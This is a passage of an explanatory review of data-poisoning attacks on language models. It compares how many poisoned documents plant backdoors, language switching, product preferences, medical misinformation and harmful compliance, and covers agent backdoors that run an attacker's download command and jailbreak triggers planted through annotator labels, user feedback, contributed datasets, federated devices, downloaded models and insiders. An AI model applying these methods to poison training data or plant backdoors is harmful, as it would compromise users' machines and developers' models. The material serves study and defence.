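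Later fine-tuning studies mostly support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but their thresholds differ widely. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls, which are requests from the model to outside software, in 161 training runs of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when the 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range for GPT-3.5, but they are stronger evidence that a high share of poisoned data can't make up for too few examples.

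*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied small add-ons that developers train instead of retraining a whole model. In a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 98% of the time with 35 poisoned examples. The larger model needed fewer examples than one with 1.5 billion parameters.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) provides the clearest exception. Its planted behaviour is replying in German to a user called Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data weakened the effect once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the peak success rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. Dilution therefore mattered much more near the threshold than above it. The threshold appeared to depend on the batch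 size, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally know.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) fitted curves relating the poisoning rate to the strength of the effect, for both gibberish and language switching. It found that sensitivity changed with model size and as pretraining went on. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore unlikely to be the same for every model and every stage of training.

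### How quickly clean training removes a backdoor

A backdoor that works right after the poisoning may not last until the model reaches users. Souly and colleagues trained some of the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to show why. In fine-tuning, poison at the start of the dataset almost stopped working after 100,000 clean examples. An attacker whose pages happen to come early in training could therefore lose much of the effect.

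They also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5. The test favours the defender, because the training directly contradicts the planted behaviour, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Compliance with harmful requests is an exception, since every safety team trains against it. That could also explain why it was the only behaviour that didn't survive in Zhang's experiments.

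Souly and colleagues did not put the models poisoned with 250 documents through realistic post-training. Their pretraining experiments covered only gibberish and language switching, which Anthropic calls low-stakes behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for harmful behaviour or larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way to steal data.

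Other writers have dropped these qualifications. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) presents as a general finding that the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. It adds that the International AI Safety Report used the result to challenge the belief that larger datasets dilute poison. The result does challenge that belief, but it doesn't establish that 250 documents are enough to produce every behaviour an attacker might want.

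### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues studied a more dangerous behaviour. They tried to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, download and run a script from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb and let the attacker write 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The models then went through clean post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

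One version of the backdoor used a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. Another used file paths containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in that company's own work. The table shows the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. Hu's team sampled 32 answers for each prompt, and "within 32 attempts" means at least one contained the malicious command.

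| Parameters | File path, within 32 attempts | File path, per attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7%, because an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but the 50.9% is a better guide to the risk on a single task. Repeated attempts also help less than they would if each were independent. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, 32 attempts would produce at least one success 44% of the time. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the successes cluster on a small group of vulnerable prompts.

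The test for the file-path trigger was also easier than the test for the rare string. The file-path prompts asked the agent to set up a system, and at least one asked it to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running something was a natural response. The researchers excluded download and installation tasks from the rare-string test. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%.

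Unpoisoned models never produced the attacker's command, which shows that it came from the poison. The poisoned models almost never produced it on other shell tasks without a trigger. But these controls didn't include the same setup requests with a different company's path, so it is less certain that the company's name triggered the backdoor.

Even with these reservations, the result is more worrying than one in which the model only outputs gibberish. A command that hands over the user's computer survived three stages of clean post-training, and larger models were more vulnerable. If the attack depends on the poisoning rate, however, the attacker would need 15 billion tokens to reach 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus.

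### How little of it remains at lower rates

Hu's team also reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, using one training run per rate:

| Share of tokens | Documents | Within 32 attempts | Per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The lowest poisoning rate amounts to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. Their poison worked reliably, but here the command appeared in about one answer in 1,400. The agent never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor seems to remain. But 50,000 documents worked no better than 2,500, which suggests both results are close to the limit of what one run can measure.

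In five further runs, covering both triggers and various model sizes, 250 documents never led the model to produce the command. These runs show that 250 isn't a general threshold, but they don't directly contradict the 250-document result, because Hu's documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contain an eighth as much text as the 250 behind that result.

Three models of different sizes were each trained on a corpus containing 50,000 poisoned documents. After post-training, the attack succeeded within 32 attempts on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results fit neither a constant-count rule, which would predict similar success in all three, nor a constant-rate rule, which would predict the strongest effect in the smallest model because its corpus was the smallest. Chance seems the most likely explanation, because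 even at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, success with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% between runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### Preferences that faded after fine-tuning

Graf and colleagues tried to make models favor one company over its rival, which is closer to what an advertiser or propagandist might want. They used three pairs of companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 40 tokens per parameter, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens. To measure the bias, they compared the probabilities each model assigned to paired sentences that differed only in which company came out better.

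At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference for the attacker's company rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Clean supervised fine-tuning then removed most of that increase. The smallest model kept 40% of it, or 7.4 points, and the largest kept 14%, or 2.6 points. The second-largest kept only 0.9 points. These scores come from 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so a difference of a point or two could be noise.

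Their data can also help to separate the rate from the count, although they didn't set out to do this. The number of tokens in each dataset follows from the size of the model, so the poisoned tokens can be worked out:

| Parameters | Share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
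| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

In the first two rows, a tenfold difference in rate had no effect before fine-tuning, as the count view predicts. In the last two rows, the higher rate had a larger effect. Overall, the count is a better guide than the rate, but only a rough one, and it is little help in predicting what will survive fine-tuning.

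### Why the results point in opposite directions

Hu's backdoor grew stronger in larger models, while Graf's preference faded more in them. The two studies differ in so many ways that no single explanation is certain.

One obvious difference is the planted behaviour. Clean fine-tuning data doesn't contain a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor. A preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes. But this can't be the full explanation, because Zhang and colleagues planted product preferences that survived two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used different fine-tuning data from Graf's and tested 100 comparisons instead of three. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, their models were also trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 52 million for Graf's largest.

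The way the documents present the behaviour can matter even more. Hu's team compared documents that state a rule in ordinary prose with documents that imitate a conversation in which the model follows it. With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on the prose documents and 3.2% after training on the conversational ones. The other two studies used methods closer to the conversational documents. Graf and colleagues also drew their poison for each experiment from 40 short exchanges, while Hu's documents covered thousands of topics. Even at the lowest rate, Graf's larger models must have seen each exchange hundreds of times. Nobody has tested whether a company preference would survive better if prose documents stated it as a fact.

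The metrics are also hard to compare. Hu's main figure counts a prompt as a success if one answer in 32 contains the command, which makes a weak backdoor look stronger than it is. Graf's score detects slight changes in probability that a user might never notice, but it doesn't measure how often the model would recommend a product in conversation.

Finally, the two studies differ in how much data the models saw. All of Hu's models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest and largest saw the same amount of poison. In Graf's study, the dataset grew with the model, so larger models saw more poison at the same poisoning rate. That should have made the preference more durable in larger models, which makes its fading more surprising. But Graf's largest model is smaller than Hu's middle one, and preferences may start to last longer at sizes Graf's team didn't test.

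### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

There is also a theoretical argument that the amount of poison should scale with the dataset. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) relate the poison a classifier can withstand to how much clean data the task requires. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify some input correctly. The conjecture is that, with N training examples, no defence can tolerate more than

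Θ(N/n)

poisoned ones. The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The attacker can add and remove examples and knows the distribution of the clean data.

The intuition is that if N/n of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of n, the smallest useful size, contains one poisoned example on average and can no longer be trusted. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several simplified problems. In one, all inputs are equally common and their labels are unrelated, so a model can only memorise them. With a million training examples and 10,000 distinct inputs, each input appears about 100 times. A learner needs on the order of 10,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input, so N/n is also about 100. An attacker who alters roughly that many examples can erase the evidence for that input's label.

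For a given task, n is fixed, so doubling the dataset doubles the lethal dose, which is the amount of poison that would defeat every defence. This resembles the rate view but is consistent with a constant count, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence, while Souly and colleagues trained models without any. A much smaller amount can be enough against a developer who doesn't use a defence.

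Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a defence should be possible when the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. An attack that uses a constant 250 poisoned examples meets this condition, so in theory larger datasets should make it easier to stop.

Levine and Feizi's defence, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. Each added document can affect only one part, so 250 documents can corrupt at most 250 models. With 501 models, the remaining 251 would outvote the corrupted ones if those 251 all gave the same output. But each model would train on only 1/501 of the data. With a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that is about 30 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for a model with 1.5 billion parameters under the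 Chinchilla scaling rule. No developer of a leading model would accept that loss of capability. Voting is also harder when the outputs are whole paragraphs instead of labels.

The memorisation example also suggests why some attacks might need a fixed number of poisoned examples and others a fixed share of the dataset. If an input makes up a share p of the N clean examples, about pN clean examples contradict the poison. This number is zero for a made-up trigger phrase, however large the corpus, but it grows with the corpus for a common question about vaccines. If this reasoning carries over to language models, attackers who want to change a model's answers on a widely discussed subject should need more poison for larger datasets.

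Graf's results are only weak evidence on this point. Before fine-tuning, a similar number of poisoned tokens shifted preferences about equally in datasets of 2.6 and 28 billion tokens. But the larger dataset was used to train a larger model, which may learn faster, and direct comparisons of two car makers are probably rare on the web.

### Medical misinformation

Vaccines are a better test because the web already contains a lot of accurate text about them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted AI-generated medical misinformation into the Pile. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

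TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the lowest in the study. The 4.8% increase over a clean model is more informative, because clean models also make mistakes. That increase is modest compared with the near-total success of some backdoors, but the attack needs no trigger and could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests did not detect the poisoning. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of known medical relationships.

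They also estimated that poisoning Llama 2, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At an average of 500 tokens per article, that is 0.001% of the 2 trillion tokens Llama 2 trained on, so the estimate assumes that the attack depends on the poisoned share of the data. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, the original 2,000 would be enough. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the first assumption gives 300,000 articles and the second still gives 2,000. Nobody appears to have trained the larger models needed to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

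Writing the articles is cheap in either case. At the same price, 300,000 would cost about $750. Getting them into the training data is harder. Anthropic similarly says of its own result that attackers were already limited mainly by access to training data, not by the exact number of examples they could insert. It adds that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. This may help the attacker less than Anthropic implies, because the experiments counted separate documents scattered through training, and Souly and colleagues found that concentrating poison in a few batches made it less efficient.

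## Attackers with access beyond the public web

An attacker can poison pretraining data by publishing a web page, but most of what a developer uses after pretraining is harder to reach. The table lists other kinds of access, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Channel | Who has access | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| User feedback | Anyone with an account | Prompts and ratings, but not the model's answers |
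| Contributed datasets | Anyone whose dataset a developer adopts | Instructions and answers |
| Preference labels | Hired annotators | Which of two answers counts as better, and sometimes the prompt |
| Federated learning | Anyone who controls some of the devices | The data on those devices, or the updates they send |
| Downloaded models | Whoever trained or republished the model | The weights (the model's parameters) |
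| Stored data and training systems | Staff and intruders | Potentially everything |

### Ratings from ordinary users

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, and some developers use these ratings in post-training. Users who rate answers can therefore influence post-training while remaining outsiders. They choose the prompt and the rating, but they can only rate answers that the model writes, which seems to make it hard to teach the model anything new.

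In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this with prompts that sometimes lead the model to state a chosen falsehood. The attacker upvotes the falsehood and downvotes the correct answer. The researchers simulated the attack on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them (10%) poisoned. One falsehood was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists.

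When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, it picked the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. But when asked what a wag was, it went back to its original answer, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. The falsehood appeared in 16% of open-ended answers in a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, but half of those examples were poisoned, and no ordinary user could supply half of a developer's feedback.

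Insecure code was much easier to plant than the invented animal. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding requests skipped a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this attack only has to make the model prefer code it can already write, while the invented animal contradicts what the model has learned.

One person could submit the number of ratings required. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model gave the false answer to multiple-choice questions about false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before the attack. But a popular chatbot may collect far more than 10,000 ratings, and its developer may filter them. The result also depends on the training method. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under direct preference optimisation comparable, but they report figures of 11% on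 multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

Spammers have tried this kind of attack on Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large-scale attempts to mislead its spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", which is a dirty-label attack that needs only ordinary accounts. Bursztein doesn't report how well the attempts worked. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report. An attacker can respond by using more accounts, and Bursztein notes that limits on individual accounts have already helped create a black market in accounts.

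### Contributed instruction data

Someone who contributes examples to an instruction dataset writes the answers as well as the prompts. In the early 2020s, developers often merged many public instruction datasets, and at least one large academic collection invited anyone to submit tasks. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested what a malicious contributor could do. They trained models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, with 100 poisoned examples (about 2%) spread over five of the datasets. They wanted the model to judge any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", to be positive.

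The attack carried over to 13 tasks that were not in the training data. It succeeded 92.8% of the time when the attacker could use wrong labels and 55.6% of the time when the labels had to be correct. With 400 correctly labelled examples, the success rate rose to 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. For this attack, the number of poisoned tasks mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. When they spread 756 poisoned examples over two tasks, the phrase lowered the model's scores by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop in an unpoisoned model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. A stranger who contributes a single dataset would therefore struggle to cause such general damage.

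*PoisonForge* is a more recent test of the same channel. Its attacker hides ten poisoned pairs among 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples, which a practitioner then downloads from a public repository and uses unchecked. The attacker has a modest goal, such as making the model mention a particular country, year, animal or person whenever it writes a poem, and needs no trigger. Under the most effective of 16 attack designs, 11 of 12 open models did this in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all designs was 38.8% for poems, and 22.0% and 12.3% for two story-writing tasks.

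The test favors the attacker because the 1,000 clean examples come from other tasks, so the ten poisoned poems are the only poems in the training data. A few hundred ordinary poems in the dataset would contradict the poison, and the attack might then need many more poisoned examples.

The training method also made a large difference. The average success rate was 43.1% when the developer used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, but only 4.7% when the developer retrained the whole model. *PoisonForge* attributes this gap to the add-on concentrating the effect of the poison. But part of the gap may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower for full retraining. Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate greatly increases the amount of poison needed.

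Whoever publishes a dataset can easily poison 1% of it, since they control all of it. Getting a developer to choose that dataset is harder. A small team that downloads whatever suits its task could plausibly choose it, but a large company that commissions its own data is much less likely to.

### Preference labels from annotators

Large developers also pay people to compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. They then train the language model on a set of prompts to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

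*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an annotator who adds a secret trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. The annotator controls the prompts and the labels but not the answers. If the attack works, anyone who knows the trigger can get the finished model to comply with harmful requests on any subject. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

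The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safe answer about 73% of the time, whether or not the trigger was present. With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), that rate fell to 42.5% when the trigger was present, and with 5% poisoned, it fell to 28.2%. Accuracy without the trigger didn't fall, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the problem.

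Corrupting the finished language model took about ten times as much poison. The backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned. The annotator can't label anything during the second stage of training, when the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker targeted only one topic, murder, but the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics. It was also enough if the developer ran the second stage for two passes over the prompts instead of one.

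Rando and Tramèr say 5% might be impractical. In a team of 100 annotators with equal workloads, that would be the entire output of five people. They also assume that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers, and that the developer reuses the prompts in the second stage. They point out that a developer could have one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers.

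They also suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, because two passes at 3% had less effect than one pass at 5%. This is weak evidence against the importance of the poison count, since the second pass repeated the same prompts and the researchers never changed the dataset's size.

An annotator may have even less control, choosing only between two answers to someone else's prompt. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this arguably the most realistic case. It analyses mathematically how few labels an attacker must flip to steer a reward model towards a chosen target.

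Other studies have reported thresholds below 5%. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model, and another in which 0.5% poisoned data planted a harmful backdoor through direct preference optimisation. In a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, these shares would be about 130 and 210 comparisons, which one annotator could easily supply. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, which may explain why less poison is enough.

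Even then, a model can learn a preference without acting on it much. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons. After training, a Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of test cases, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But the preference carried over only partly when the models wrote their own answers to new prompts. Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern with their invented animal. Success rates from multiple-choice tests or reward models can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be in conversation.

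### The appeal of small datasets

Feedback, contributed instructions and preference labels all go into post-training. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that instruction datasets are small compared with a pretraining corpus. Each poisoned example therefore makes up a larger share of an instruction dataset.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning barely depends on the size of the dataset, so the larger share may not be the main advantage. Developers tend to train on a small dataset several times, which repeats each poisoned example. *PoisonForge* used six passes and Wan and colleagues used ten. When Wan's team stopped after two passes, the attack's success rate fell from 92.8% to 21.4%, although accuracy on normal inputs also fell by 4.5%. Post-training also comes late, so less clean training follows to weaken the poison's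 effect.

The same small size makes the data easier to protect. A few people can read 1,000 examples and trace each one to its author, which is impossible for trillions of tokens of web text. Automatic checks can help too. Wan and colleagues removed half of their poisoned examples by discarding the 6.3% of the data that a partly trained model predicted worst. This cut the attack's success rate to 35.2%, but it also reduced accuracy by 3.0%.

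Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is usually private and safe. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's ability to get poison into this data is less well studied. The experiments by Wan and colleagues, by Rando and Tramèr, and in *PoisonForge* all begin with the poison already in the dataset. They don't measure how often a dishonest contributor would get past a reviewer, so they provide no equivalent of the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments.

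### Phones that train a shared model

In federated learning, the training data stays on users' devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A central server averages the changes from many devices and updates the shared model. Google trains next-word prediction in its keyboard app, Gboard, this way.

An attacker can put bad data on some of the phones, which is data poisoning. They can also break into the phones and send changes of their own design, which is model poisoning. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that researchers had assumed far too many compromised devices. Leading papers on attacks let the attacker control up to 25% of devices, and papers on defences went up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

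Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For Gboard, that would still be a million phones for data poisoning or 100,000 for model poisoning. They estimate that a phone costs about $25, so buying 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious software compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access to other people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or demanding ransoms.

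These limits come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of hacked phones, and two of the four researchers worked at Google. But even limits ten times as high would be far below 25%.

The researchers then tested how much damage an attacker within these limits could do to a server that simply averages the changes:

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning on 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning on 0.01% of devices |
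|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that such a system is highly robust. This is reasonable for data poisoning, but model poisoning lowered accuracy by as much as ten percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper calls a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, significant for a real product.

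Simple defences removed most of this damage. When the server used them, attackers with 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most tests. Limiting how much data each device can contribute is one effective measure against data poisoning. The attacker in these tests could load a phone with up to 100 times the normal amount, at which point 0.1% of the devices would hold about 9% of all the training examples.

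Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on overall accuracy. Their estimates of how many phones an attacker can control also apply to backdoors, but their accuracy results don't.

Federated learning also takes place among small groups of organisations, such as banks or hospitals. The researchers found that data poisoning had no effect in this setting, even when the server simply averaged the members' updates. They consider model poisoning unlikely because the members sign contracts and maintain their software professionally. This conclusion relies heavily on the contracts, since one dishonest member of a group of 100 would already be 1% of the participants.

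### Models that arrive already poisoned

Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that fine-tuning a model someone else trained is common. Whoever trained such a model, or republished an altered copy of it, controls all of its weights and, like the outside company in BadNets, can poison any share of the data. The main uncertainty is whether the poison survives the downloader's fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and their results are useful evidence here even though they had an outside attacker in mind. In their largest model, the version triggered by file paths worked within 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and the two later stages of clean training barely changed that rate.

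Testing the model before fine-tuning wouldn't have helped much either. The poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. They also rarely produced the malicious command before fine-tuning, because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format used for requests. The backdoor emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format. A company could therefore check a downloaded base model carefully and still activate a backdoor through its own harmless training.

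A malicious supplier could probably do better than this, since Hu's attacker controlled nothing but 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. Poison can also spread to people who never download the model. *PoisonForge* cites work by Chaudhari and colleagues in which as few as 25 poisoned examples biased a model, and the bias grew stronger in a second model trained on the first model's answers.

### Staff and intruders

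An employee with write access to the training data, or an intruder with that employee's password, can alter or delete stored examples, change labels and add text after the filters have run. This access would justify the assumption in many image studies that the attacker can modify a large part of a dataset. The practical limit is how much an attacker can change before a colleague notices.

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting advanced AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list insiders, hostile states, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among the main threats. They consider poisoned pretraining or post-training data the most important route for such attackers. They argue that security tools can flag a change to ordinary program code, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model.

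Poisoning isn't always an insider's best option. Someone who can replace the finished weights doesn't have to wait for a training run or worry whether the poison will survive it. Shejwalkar's team similarly argues that in federated learning, an insider at an app's developer who could compromise a tenth of all phones could probably take over the server instead. Data poisoning probably suits insiders with narrower permissions, such as a contractor who can submit examples but can't modify the model.

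Much less public evidence exists about these attackers than about those who use expired domains or web comments. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening, but the attacker in the case they describe was an outsider who used public code repositories, where anyone can upload code. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and that this let users bypass the model's safety measures. Companies have little reason to publicise tampering by their own staff, so published cases would be a poor guide to how common it is.

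In their fictional example of an intrusion, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal the credentials of engineers at an AI company, study its data filters from the inside, and then fill public code repositories with material that the filters will accept. They never touch the stored data. An attacker can thus use inside knowledge to make an outsider's attack more likely to succeed. The usual measures against insiders, such as access controls and tamper-proof logs, would protect the company's own files but not the public repositories. Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend filtering for poisoned content and keeping auditable records of where training data came from.

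### When an attacker still needs inside access

Attackers can carry out some poisoning attacks cheaply through the web, but may still need an insider for others. An attacker who only wants a model to produce gibberish after a trigger has little reason to bribe an employee if 250 web documents are enough. But Hu's team could reliably plant a backdoor that runs commands only when they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. If the attack depends on that share rather than on the number of documents, outsiders have little chance against the largest models. An employee could add the documents directly, although colleagues might notice an addition of that size.

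Inside access also helps attackers implant behaviour that safety training normally removes, such as complying with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues couldn't make such behaviour last by poisoning pretraining data, but Souly and colleagues implanted it through fine-tuning data, and Rando and Tramèr did so through preference labels. Present evidence suggests that an attacker is more likely to create this kind of backdoor by infiltrating a data contractor than by publishing web pages.

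At many companies, insiders and suppliers may be the only attackers who can poison a model. If a bank trains a fraud detector on its own transaction records, for example, an attacker can't poison it by publishing on the web. Fraudsters might still influence the records through the transactions they make, but to change the labels or stored history they would need an insider's help or access to the bank's systems.
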